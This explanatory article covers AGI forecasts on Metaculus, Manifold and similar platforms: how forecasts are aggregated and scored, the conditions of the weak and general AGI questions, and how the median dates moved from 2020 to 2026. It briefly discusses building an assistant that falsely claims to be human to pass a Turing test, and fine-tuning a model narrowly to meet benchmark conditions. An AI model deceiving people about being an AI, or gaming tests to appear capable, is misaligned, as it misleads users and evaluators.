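# AGI timeline forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

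## How platforms turn many opinions into one date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Several websites and research groups publish forecasts of when it will arrive, as dates or percentages, and journalists and officials quote these figures. "Broad range of tasks" is too vague to bet on, so each platform substitutes its own test. The published figure is a forecast of when an AI system will pass that test.

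Five organisations supply most of the figures. Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, is a free website where anyone can post probabilities for future events and be scored for accuracy. Manifold is a prediction market, where users trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. They trade in play money that they cannot freely turn into cash. Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange where people trade such contracts for dollars. Polymarket is a real-money prediction market that settles in cryptocurrency. The Forecasting Research Institute is a non-profit that runs forecasting tournaments and repeated surveys, largely to compare specialists with people who have a record of accurate forecasts.

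Metaculus has the longest-running forecasts of when AGI will arrive. This section uses its question on the "first general AI system" (the general AI question) as a worked example. The question has been open since August 2020, and its test includes robotics.

### Entering a forecast

A user answers the general AI question by drawing a probability distribution, a curve over the calendar in which the area under the curve between any two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a square slider moves the peak of the curve, round sliders change its shape, and a user with more than one scenario in mind can add further curves, each with its own weight. Somebody who thinks that current methods will either succeed by about 2030 or stall for a generation might put 60% into a narrow hump around 2029 and 40% into a broad one around 2060. The calendar on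 this question stops at 2199, but a user can also assign some probability to "later than that", which in practice includes "never".

The site shows three dates below the curve. According to the forecast, the event has a 25% chance of happening by the lower quartile date, a 50% chance by the median, and a 75% chance by the upper quartile.

### Combining the entries

Metaculus merges all these curves into one, the community prediction. It keeps only the latest entry from each forecaster, leaves out bots by default, and lines up the remaining entries from the oldest to the newest. The entry in place *n* then gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer entries count for more. (*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the same function but counts *n* along each forecaster's own series of updates. Metaculus ranks the forecasters against one another, and its own account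 is the one to follow.)

On a large question, the formula heavily favors recent entries. With 1,900 standing entries, roughly the number of people who have forecast on the general AI question, the newest entry has about 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 0.05% under equal weighting. The newest 60 or so have half the weight, and the newest 190 have about nine-tenths. A headline such as "1,900 forecasters predict" therefore overstates how many people have much influence on the date at any moment. The weighting also lets the aggregate respond quickly to news, since a few dozen people updating their forecasts can move it even if everyone else has stopped looking.

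The formula is also the main protection against stale forecasts. Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast that its owner has left unchanged for too long, but the default limit is 10% of the question's lifetime. The question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199, so its limit is almost 18 years. Users whose view hasn't changed can click to "reaffirm" their forecast, which puts it back among the newest.

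These weights don't depend on accuracy, so a newcomer who signed up yesterday counts for more than a forecaster with an excellent record who last updated months ago. Metaculus used to compute a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) notes that it gave more weight to historically accurate forecasters. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, probably with little loss of accuracy. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction.

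On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is a weighted median of the individual probabilities. On questions with a numerical or date answer, Metaculus combines forecasters' whole probability curves, as *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes. If half the weight belongs to people who are sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and the other half to people who are sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055, the combined curve has two humps. Its median falls somewhere between 2030 and 2045, when no forecaster expects AGI to arrive. A wide range in the community prediction can therefore mean either that each forecaster is unsure or that confident forecasters disagree, and readers can't tell which from the three printed dates.

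There is decent evidence that the method works on ordinary questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the community prediction beat 99.5% of the entrants in a large annual forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024, and that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus is describing its own product, but anyone can inspect its track record. A larger limitation is that the track record covers only questions that have resolved, most of which ran for months or a few years.

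### Reading the general AI question

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus community prediction for the general AI question had a median of 8 November 2030, a lower quartile of 26 March 2028 and an upper quartile of October 2036. These dates divide the forecast into four outcomes, each with a 25% probability: a system passes the test before late March 2028, between then and early November 2030, between then and October 2036, or later or never.

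If the probability is spread evenly within each of the four parts, the forecast gives AGI about a 42% chance of arriving before 2030, 9% in 2030 and 49% after it. Such a reading is usually shortened to "the crowd expects AGI in 2030", but on the same assumption 2027 is twice as likely, at about 18%, because the first quarter of the probability falls within the 17 months after the reading.

The shorthand also hides the forecast's lopsided shape. The lower quartile is two years and seven months before the median, while the upper quartile is almost six years after it. A reader who infers "2030, give or take three years" from the first half of the distribution will badly underestimate how late the second half extends. The average, which is what statisticians mean by the "expected" date, is later than the median because the distribution has a very long right tail. In August 2025, when the median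 was July 2032, the forecast still had 1.4% of its probability beyond 2199. Placing that 1.4% at 2200 instead of at the median would by itself add more than two years to the average. If some of it stands for "never", the average is not finite, which is a good reason to publish medians.

Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the test by November 2030, and a 25% chance that none would pass it before October 2036.

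A quartile can lie in the past. On the same day, the community prediction for an easier Metaculus question, on the first "weakly general" AI system, had a median of 3 September 2027 and a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. Metaculus settles date questions at the date on which a system met the conditions, even if the decision comes later, so a forecaster can reasonably think that the event has already happened but has not yet been recognized. Some forecasters probably do think this, and others have probably left old entries unrevised, which would produce the same pattern.

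### What the scores reward

Metaculus rewards its forecasters mostly with points, and the scoring rule determines whether they do best by reporting what they believe. A naive rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80%, but 0.80 by claiming 100%.

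A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. Metaculus uses the logarithm of p, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no questions, its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% would score 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. Entering 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an average of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. Entering 70% averages 24 points, and entering 90% averages 21. Entering 99% gains 99 points if the event happens but loses 564 if it does not, for an average loss of 34.

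Forecasters can expect their best score by entering the probabilities they actually believe, and overconfidence can lower their score sharply. For date questions, the score also uses a logarithm, here of the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the date the event occurred. A narrow curve therefore scores very well if it is in the right place and very badly if it is not.

Scoring gives forecasters only a weak incentive on a question that may stay open until 2199. A forecaster who thinks AGI is fifty years away may not live to receive the points. Metaculus also weights each forecast by the share of the question's *scheduled* life during which it stood, and if the question resolves early, all the remaining time counts as zero. The general AI question is scheduled to stay open for 179 years, so if it resolves in November 2030, it will have been open for about 6% of that time. The best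 Baseline score that Metaculus allows on a question of this type is +183. A user who had held a forecast worth that score since the first day would receive about 10 points, and a user who first made it in October 2026 would receive about 4.

Metaculus includes the zeros because some questions, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve early only as a yes. Without the zeros, forecasters could raise their scores by claiming near certainty of a yes at first and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached. The rule therefore remains proper, meaning that forecasters on the general AI question maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. But working out what they believe improves their score very little, and the same week of research would improve it far more on a question that closes in three months.

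Scores can also reward copying. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, believed a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question "with no thought". Copying slows the aggregate's response to news, because people who copy seldom return to update their forecasts. Metaculus has since changed its scoring, but it acknowledges that copying still earns decent scores, and in many tournaments it initially hides the community prediction to discourage the practice. The aggregate on the general AI question has been visible for years, so the forecasts may be less independent than their number suggests. People presumably keep forecasting there mainly from a desire to be right, which Metaculus lists first among their motives, along with curiosity and some public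 spirit.

### From a contract price to a probability

Prediction markets instead derive a probability from trading. If a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes some test before 2030, and nothing otherwise, it might trade at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to receive 40 cents for every 30 spent and buys, while one who puts it at 20% sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance. If the price settles at 35 cents, observers read it as a probability of 35%. This reading is rough because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money for years can all distort the price. Traders with more money also have more influence on the price, whereas each Metaculus user has one entry. A contract covers a single deadline, so it corresponds to one point on the Metaculus curve. The distribution of 26 October 2026 would imply a price of 25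 cents for a contract on the same test with a deadline of 26 March 2028, and 50 cents for one with a deadline of 8 November 2030.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Anyone can join Metaculus or Manifold, but the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its participants and reports forecasts from two kinds of them separately.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy on questions that have resolved. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a four-year tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. The tournament data in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) consist of 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions, mostly about geopolitics. After each season the project gave the title to roughly the most accurate 2% of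 forecasters. Metaculus similarly selects its paid "Pro Forecasters" from users with top scores, at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and a habit of explaining their reasoning clearly. Both groups earned their titles on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, so their records are evidence of general judgment but little direct evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

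Organisers choose domain experts for their professional knowledge of the subject. For AI, this usually means published research, a post at a laboratory or university, or a recommendation from others in the field. Experts do not need a forecasting record, and many have never had a forecast scored. A machine-learning researcher may also be an excellent forecaster, so a study that compares experts with forecasters has to decide which group to put that person in.

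## The two Metaculus AGI questions, condition by condition

Metaculus's two main AGI dates come from separate questions, each requiring a single AI system to pass four tests. The easier "weak AGI" question (number 3479) requires a text-only Turing test, a test of understanding pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and an old Atari game. The harder "general AI" question (number 5121) requires a two-hour Turing test, the assembly of a model car, a broad knowledge exam and a programming exam. In 2026 Metaculus still listed both questions as open. AI systems had clearly reached some of the thresholds individually, but Metaculus had not accepted any system as meeting all four conditions of either question.

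### Titles, authors and edits

Anthony (2020) opened the weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. The user name presumably belongs to Anthony Aguirre, Metaculus' co-founder. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the same four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", without the qualifier "weak". Its author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and conceded that this one set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than an existing Metaculus question about human-machine parity.

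By March 2023, when Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduced the question, Metaculus had changed the title and definition to refer to a "weakly general AI system" and removed the remark about a lower bar. The wording of the four tests and their thresholds had not changed, so forecasters who read the conditions were still answering the same question, though those who went by the title may have thought it was an easier one.

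Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, wrote the general AI question. Its title was also grander at first: Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* lists it in June 2022 as "Date of Artificial General Intelligence". In this case the conditions must have changed as well. The question opened in August 2020, but the text copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* refers to a knowledge benchmark from September 2020 and a programming benchmark from May 2021, so people who forecast in the first nine months were working from different conditions. Barnett seems to have lost confidence in the later conditions too. In a comment that is evidently his, under the heading *Barnettian AGI*, he calls the definition "out of date" and recommends a newer question of his own, which uses a single, stricter Turing test.

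### The weak AGI question

**The Turing test.** In a Turing test, judges converse with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. The weak AGI question requires a system that can reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest held yearly from 1991 to 2019, and its silver medal was for a program that judges could not distinguish from a human in text conversation. No program ever won the silver medal. Since the contest no longer exists, someone else has to run a test, and someone has to decide whether it is comparable.

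The best candidates are two experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, in one experiment and paid participants recruited online in the other, with 284 people and 1,023 games in total. A system indistinguishable from the humans would be judged the human in 50% of its games.

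Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time, and the rate was similar for students (69%) and online participants (76%). They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, judges picked them 36% and 38% of the time.

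The experiments used ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, as a control. Judges took it for the human in 23% of its games, slightly more than the 21% for GPT-4o. This suggests that five minutes with untrained judges is a fairly weak test. Rounds of the Loebner contest lasted up to 25 minutes in the 2010s. Still, the Metaculus condition specifies neither a duration nor expert judges, and a win rate of 73% in two preregistered experiments is a good case that GPT-4.5 met it. If Metaculus rejected these experiments, it would probably be because the conversations were too short.

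**The Winograd test.** A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The condition requires a score of at least 90% on a robust collection of these problems, for example WinoGrande, which has about 44,000. Humans score about 94%, and guessing between the two options gets 50%.

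AI systems passed this threshold years ago. Google's ST-MoE scored 96% in 2022 after training on WinoGrande's own practice problems. General-purpose models came close without such training, with OpenAI reporting 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. The condition doesn't rule out training on the benchmark, so ST-MoE's score qualifies. However, ST-MoE was a text model and could not have attempted the other three tests.

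**SAT mathematics.** The system must match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016, the 75th percentile was 600 out of 800. The system is given only images of the exam pages, so it must read the diagrams and layout itself.

The required SAT score is no obstacle, since OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023 and later models read images much better. The difficulty is that the March 2023 wording requires the system to have had "less than ten SAT exams" in its training data. Developers train frontier models on a large fraction of the public web, where old SAT exams are easy to find, and they seldom publish a list of what they used. A model could get every question right and still fail this condition, or meet it without anyone outside the company being able to tell. Under a strict reading, a developer would have to filter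 SAT exams out of the training data and say so, which no developer has an obvious reason to do. If Metaculus waived the restriction, this condition would be among the easiest on either list.

The last test is **Montezuma's Revenge**, a 1984 platform game in which the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The system has to learn the game from the screen image and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

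The game was notorious among AI researchers because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, which leaves a program that learns by trial and error with almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which outplayed humans at many other games, scored zero. OpenAI made progress in 2018 by rewarding its program for reaching unfamiliar scenes, and in some runs the program found all 24 rooms. But its standard runs used 1.97 billion frames of play, which at 60 frames a second is about 9,100 hours, or some 90 times the limit.

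A modern language model would approach Montezuma's Revenge differently. It may well have read several walkthroughs describing every room, and the condition limits hours of play but not reading or prior practice on similar games. This makes the test easier than its reputation suggests, but no general-purpose model appears to have explored all 24 rooms within the limit in a published run. It is hard to say how much of this is due to inability and how much to lack of interest, since laboratories gain little from publishing a result on a 1984 game. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader explained a bet against it by citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement that one unified system do everything.

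### The general AI question

**The two-hour Turing test.** This version is much harder than the Loebner type. The conversation lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The test is also adversarial, meaning the organizers tell judges to ask difficult questions that favor the humans and to try to unmask the machine. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but one success in a test that Metaculus' administrators consider well designed is enough.

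Nobody appears to have run such a test. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five minutes rather than two hours, used only text and had ordinary members of the public as judges. Two hours give a judge time to check whether the other party remembers details, tells a consistent life story and responds to a strange request as a person would. Developers also train commercial assistants to say that they are AI and to decline certain requests in recognizable ways, so a judge could identify one by making such a request. To enter at all, a developer would probably have to build a special version that falsely claims to be human.

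Barnett's other questions suggest what a serious test would involve. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is based on a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The bet's rules require three judges to each interview one machine and three humans for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. In the newer question that he recommends in *Barnettian AGI*, the judges and the human participants must all be experts on contemporary AI and its typical failures. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

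That last rule is more lenient than it sounds. With five human participants, the machine passes if half the judges don't rank it last. A machine indistinguishable from the humans would come last with one judge in six, so it would pass easily, and even a machine that a third of the judges correctly identified would pass. The judges' expertise and the two hours make the test difficult. In late October 2025, Metaculus users gave a median of May 2029 for the first success on this test.

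**The model car.** The system must have "general robotic capabilities". The test is to build a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for humans. One satisfactory build is enough. The system can use any suitable robot body but must work autonomously.

The task combines several skills that are hard for robots: handling small parts, applying the right force, noticing when a piece is the wrong way round, and keeping track of a long sequence of steps in which an early mistake may surface only at the end. Robots controlled by AI models have made progress on shorter tasks. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, showed one folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes in 2024, and Google DeepMind showed one folding origami in 2025. There appears to be no public demonstration of a robot building a kit this complex from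 its printed instructions. This condition is probably the furthest of the eight from what AI systems have demonstrated.

A failure might also reflect the hardware more than the AI. A system could correctly identify where each screw goes and still fail because its robot hand is clumsy. But engineers could also get a robot through one particular kit with precise machinery and extensive preparation for it. The words "general robotic capabilities" seem to exclude such a robot, although the single demonstration wouldn't show whether it had succeeded this way.

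**The knowledge exam.** The third condition uses the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), which has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The system must average 90% across the subjects and score at least 75% in each. The benchmark's creators estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would average about 90%, so no individual human is likely to meet this condition.

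Leading models passed 90% overall in 2024. The 75% floor is harder to judge because the benchmark contains mistakes. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), checked samples from its subjects and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some questions were unclear, some had several correct answers or none, and in many the official answer was wrong. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75% against the official key, while one that had memorized the key would do well. Metaculus would have to decide whether a corrected version of the exam counts. If it does, current models probably meet this condition. If only the original key counts, they have met the 90% average but may not have met the 75% floor.

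**The programming exam.** The Automated Programming Progress Standard (APPS) is a collection of 10,000 programming problems, each with tests to run on the submitted program. The system must solve at least 90% of the "interview-level" problems, which are the middle of three difficulty grades and roughly what a software company might ask a job applicant. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and that program must pass all of the problem's tests.

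When the benchmark appeared in 2021, the best model its creators tried solved under 1% of these problems. AI systems have since become far better at programming, and developers have mostly stopped reporting APPS scores in favor of harder benchmarks. Current models may well score above 90%, but no widely known result confirms this. Someone with access to a frontier model could probably find out in a few days. A high score would need some checking, because the tests are too sparse to catch many mistakes. DeepMind researchers developing AlphaCode found in 2022 that about 60% of a sample of programs that passed the APPS tests were incorrect.

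### One system, and who decides

Both questions require a "unified" system and exclude any "cobbled together" from specialized parts. This requirement is much of the reason four narrow tests can serve as a proxy for general intelligence. Without it, a company could put a chatbot, a game-playing program and an exam solver behind one interface and send each task to the right component. To show that it is unified, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. According to the question text, this isn't meant as an extra test of introspection.

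Under this requirement, ST-MoE's Winograd score, GPT-4.5's Turing result and the 2018 program's 24 rooms can't be combined, because they belong to three different systems. The requirement also leaves a large gray area, because many AI products now combine a language model with tools. Suppose a model, faced with Montezuma's Revenge, writes a small learning program, trains it for 80 hours of play and then has it play the game. A skeptic would call that program a specialized subsystem. A defender would reply that the model built it unaided, much as a human might, and that this shows more generality than playing the game directly. The text doesn't settle whether such a system would qualify.

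A system can qualify by directly demonstrating all four abilities. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system has them is also enough, so in principle a company could settle either question with an announcement. On the weak AGI question, if people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. In the version of the general AI question that Manifold copied, a committee chosen the same way is a third way to qualify, not just a way to settle disputes, and the question resolves by whichever of the three comes first. The text doesn't make clear whether that committee could declare the conditions met without seeing a finished car.

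The date that counts is the first date on which the system "and its capabilities" were publicly described, for example in a paper or press release. This date can be earlier than the tests. For example, a laboratory might announce a model in March 2027, and outsiders might show in June 2028 that the same model can meet all the weak conditions. The answer would then be March 2027 if "capabilities" means the model's abilities in general, or June 2028 if it means the four specific abilities.

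### A fine-tuned model and a model without a body

A developer could fine-tune (further train) a capable language model on Winograd problems, SAT-style mathematics, human-like chat and Montezuma's Revenge, while keeping to the limits on SAT papers and hours of play. The resulting model could pass all four tests for weak AGI but be no better than before at anything else, and perhaps a little worse.

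This model meets the question's written conditions. It is a single network that performs every task with the same parameters, so it isn't cobbled together from subsystems, and it can talk about what it is doing. The conditions restrict some of the training data but don't forbid training for the tests, and they describe practice on other mathematics problems as "fair game". An opponent could point to the phrase "a single system applicable to many problems" and argue that a model drilled on four tasks violates the purpose of the rule. That argument is reasonable but weak here, because the starting model was already applicable to many problems and fine-tuning didn't change that. The committee would probably have to accept the model. The weak AGI question could therefore resolve because a small team set out to meet its conditions, in a year when AI had not otherwise changed much.

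The opposite case is a model that outperforms professionals at law, accounting, software and research, including projects that take months, but that nobody has connected to a robot. Most people would call it AGI, or at least something close, but both questions might still remain open. The weak AGI question could stay open because the developer never entered the model in a Turing test or had it play Montezuma's Revenge, and is unwilling to state that it could do both. An enthusiast with access to the model could remove most of these minor obstacles.

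On the general AI question, the obstacle is more serious. The test assumes that someone has equipped the model with "appropriate actuators", so lacking a body doesn't disqualify it. But the model has to control those actuators, and one that is good at desk work may not be able to. If it can't build the car, the question stays open, even if the model is doing most of the world's office work.

A system can meet the weak AGI question's conditions without being able to hold a job, because none of them involves a long project. A system can also transform the economy without meeting the general AI question's conditions. For people planning for changes in office work, the weak AGI date is therefore a forecast of fairly modest abilities, several of which already exist, while the general AI date also depends on progress in robotics.

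## How the Metaculus dates have moved since 2020

Metaculus' median community prediction for weak AGI moved from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 by spring 2023. The general AI median moved about as far in a single year, from mid-2057 to October 2031. Since then, neither median has moved consistently earlier or later. In the known readings, the weak AGI median has stayed between January 2026 and August 2028, and the general AI median between April 2030 and November 2033.

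### The readings

Most of the readings below come from Metaculus' own pages. The early ones come from an undated news article, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July 2023, so "spring 2023" is right to within a few months. The January 2026 reading comes from Rob Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). Two more come from copies of the question page kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Brackets give the lower and upper quartiles where known.

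| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Metaculus |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Autumn 2024 or earlier | 12 Nov 2027 (Dec 2025 – Jun 2032) | – | Metaculus |
| About Nov 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 – Mar 2032) | 31 Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
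| Before Feb 2025, probably 2024 | – | 29 Nov 2031 (Jun 2027 – Apr 2042) | Metaculus |
| Winter 2024–25 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| Feb 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 9 Aug 2025 | – | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | – | Metaculus |
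| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| Jan 2026 | – | Nov 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 Feb 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

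Three of these copies have a storage date of November 2025 but are about a year older. Metaculus shows the total number of people who have forecast on a question, which grows over time. The two misdated weak AGI copies show 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters, but the count had already reached 1,663 by July 2025. The misdated general AI copy shows 1,421, fewer than the 1,499 in February 2025.

The forecast for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence also supports this order. The copy with 1,523 forecasters shows it as 42.2 months. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by the Metaculus user casens, had the same figure on a page with news stories from 13 to 17 November 2024. Relying on the storage dates would place a general AI median of November 2031 in the autumn of 2025, between true medians of June 2033 and November 2033, and so create a drop of a year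 and a half that never happened.

### The fall of 2022 and early 2023

Most of the fall in Metaculus's AGI dates between spring 2022 and spring 2023 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people often credit with shortening AGI forecasts. On 31 October 2022, a month before the release, the median was already 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general question. By then, more than four-fifths of the weak question's fall had occurred, and about two-thirds of the general question's.

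In spring 2022, Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was the kind of unified system that both questions require. The timing of these releases fits the change in the forecasts, but that is weak evidence that they caused it.

Observers at the time weren't sure why the dates had moved either. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the new dates on 24 March 2023, and its readers on the forum LessWrong discussed a plot of the general AI series. One saw the date drift later through 2021 and then drop steeply. This reader put the turn in December 2021, before any of the 2022 models, and couldn't explain it. Another replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month,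 and suggested a possible cause, the discovery that language models reason better when they write out their steps. A third thought that forecasters had made one big revision in early 2022 and had barely changed their dates since.

Only one commenter described a personal reason for revising. This person wrote that before the public could use these AI systems, AGI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct access could show that GPT-4 worked when IBM's Watson had not. This could explain revisions in late 2022 and 2023, but not the larger fall before then.

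Some of the movement also came from new forecasters joining. According to The Decoder, the weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020 and 747 by spring 2023. Since Metaculus gives most of the weight to the newest predictions, the forecast date can move years earlier even if no early forecaster changes their mind.

### Back and forth since 2023

The dates began to move later well before 2025. Between spring 2023 and November 2024, the weak median moved 21 months later and the general median nine months later. Both then moved earlier in the winter of 2024–25, the weak median by ten months and the general median by more than two years. OpenAI had just introduced o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wiblin attributes a wave of short forecasts across the AI world to these models, though he is describing the general mood and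 doesn't quote Metaculus users.

The general date then slipped quickly, from April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, a slip of 43 months. Wiblin measures from the start of 2025, when the median was July 2031, and gets about two and a half years (28 months). He thinks the date slipped because new models improved at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but not at messier tasks such as booking a flight. He adds that much of the gain had come from giving models more time to think, and that chip supplies were too limited for companies to repeat that step on the same scale. He isn't confident in this explanation, because AI companies have so far found something new to scale up whenever an old method ran out.

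OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which many commentators called a disappointment, had no visible effect on the weak question. The median was 2 May 2027 three weeks before the release and 19 April 2027 three weeks after, then moved later in September and October.

Metaculus users can propose and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast, but the resulting list does little to explain why the dates moved. At the end of October 2025, the top factor on the weak AGI question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. The second, with 22, was an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna, presumably a joke. Factors about reliable AI agents, chip export controls and delays in connecting data centers to the power grid had one vote or none.

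In the first half of 2026, the general question's median moved earlier overall, while the weak question's moved later. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes Wiblin's podcast, noted that many experts had suddenly begun to predict very rapid progress. The general median moved from November 2033 to September 2032 between late January and mid-March, then back to February 2033 by June. The weak median continued to move later, from October 2027 to August 2028. One possible reason is that the weak question depends partly on tests that laboratories have little interest in running even as their models improve, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

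Both medians then moved sharply earlier between 26 July and 26 October 2026, the weak one by almost a year and the general one by almost two. The general question's upper quartile moved even more, from June 2041 in the June forecast to October 2036 in the October forecast. Companies released new models in those three months, but they had done so in most quarters since 2023, so the timing alone isn't enough to identify a cause.

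People were paying more attention. The weak question gained 65 comments between 20 June and 26 October 2026, compared with 52 in the eight months before. Given Metaculus' weighting, a few dozen returning forecasters would be enough to produce a move of this size. Even so, neither date was the earliest on record. In February 2025 the general median was seven months earlier, and in spring 2023 the weak median was 20 months earlier.

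### "From 50 years to five"

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes the widely known claim that Metaculus' AGI forecast fell from 50 years to five in four years. The article calls the figure a mean in a graph caption and a median in the text. It describes a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics, so the claim is about the general AI question.

The median is the better statistic for comparing these dates, because the forecast's long right tail pulls the mean later. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus's general AI question was April 2030, just over five years away, while the mean was at least 7.7 years away.

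The starting figure of 50 years is harder to confirm. It implies a median of 2070 in 2020, but the general question's median was mid-2057 in spring 2022, 35 years away, and the LessWrong plot shows it drifting later during 2021. If it was ever near 2070, that was probably in the question's first months, when few people had answered. The figure can't have come from the weak question, whose median in early 2020 was 30 years away.

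The comparison also counts the passage of time as a change of opinion. If the expected wait falls from 50 years to five over a period of four and a half years, it is 45 years shorter, but the forecast date has moved only about 40 years earlier. The rest of the drop is the time that passed between the two forecasts.

The "five years" figure also went out of date quickly. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours kept the caption but updated the text, noting that the median had risen by two years in the past year. The median was then 2033, seven years away. On 26 October 2026, it was four years away.

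### How a date should move when nothing happens

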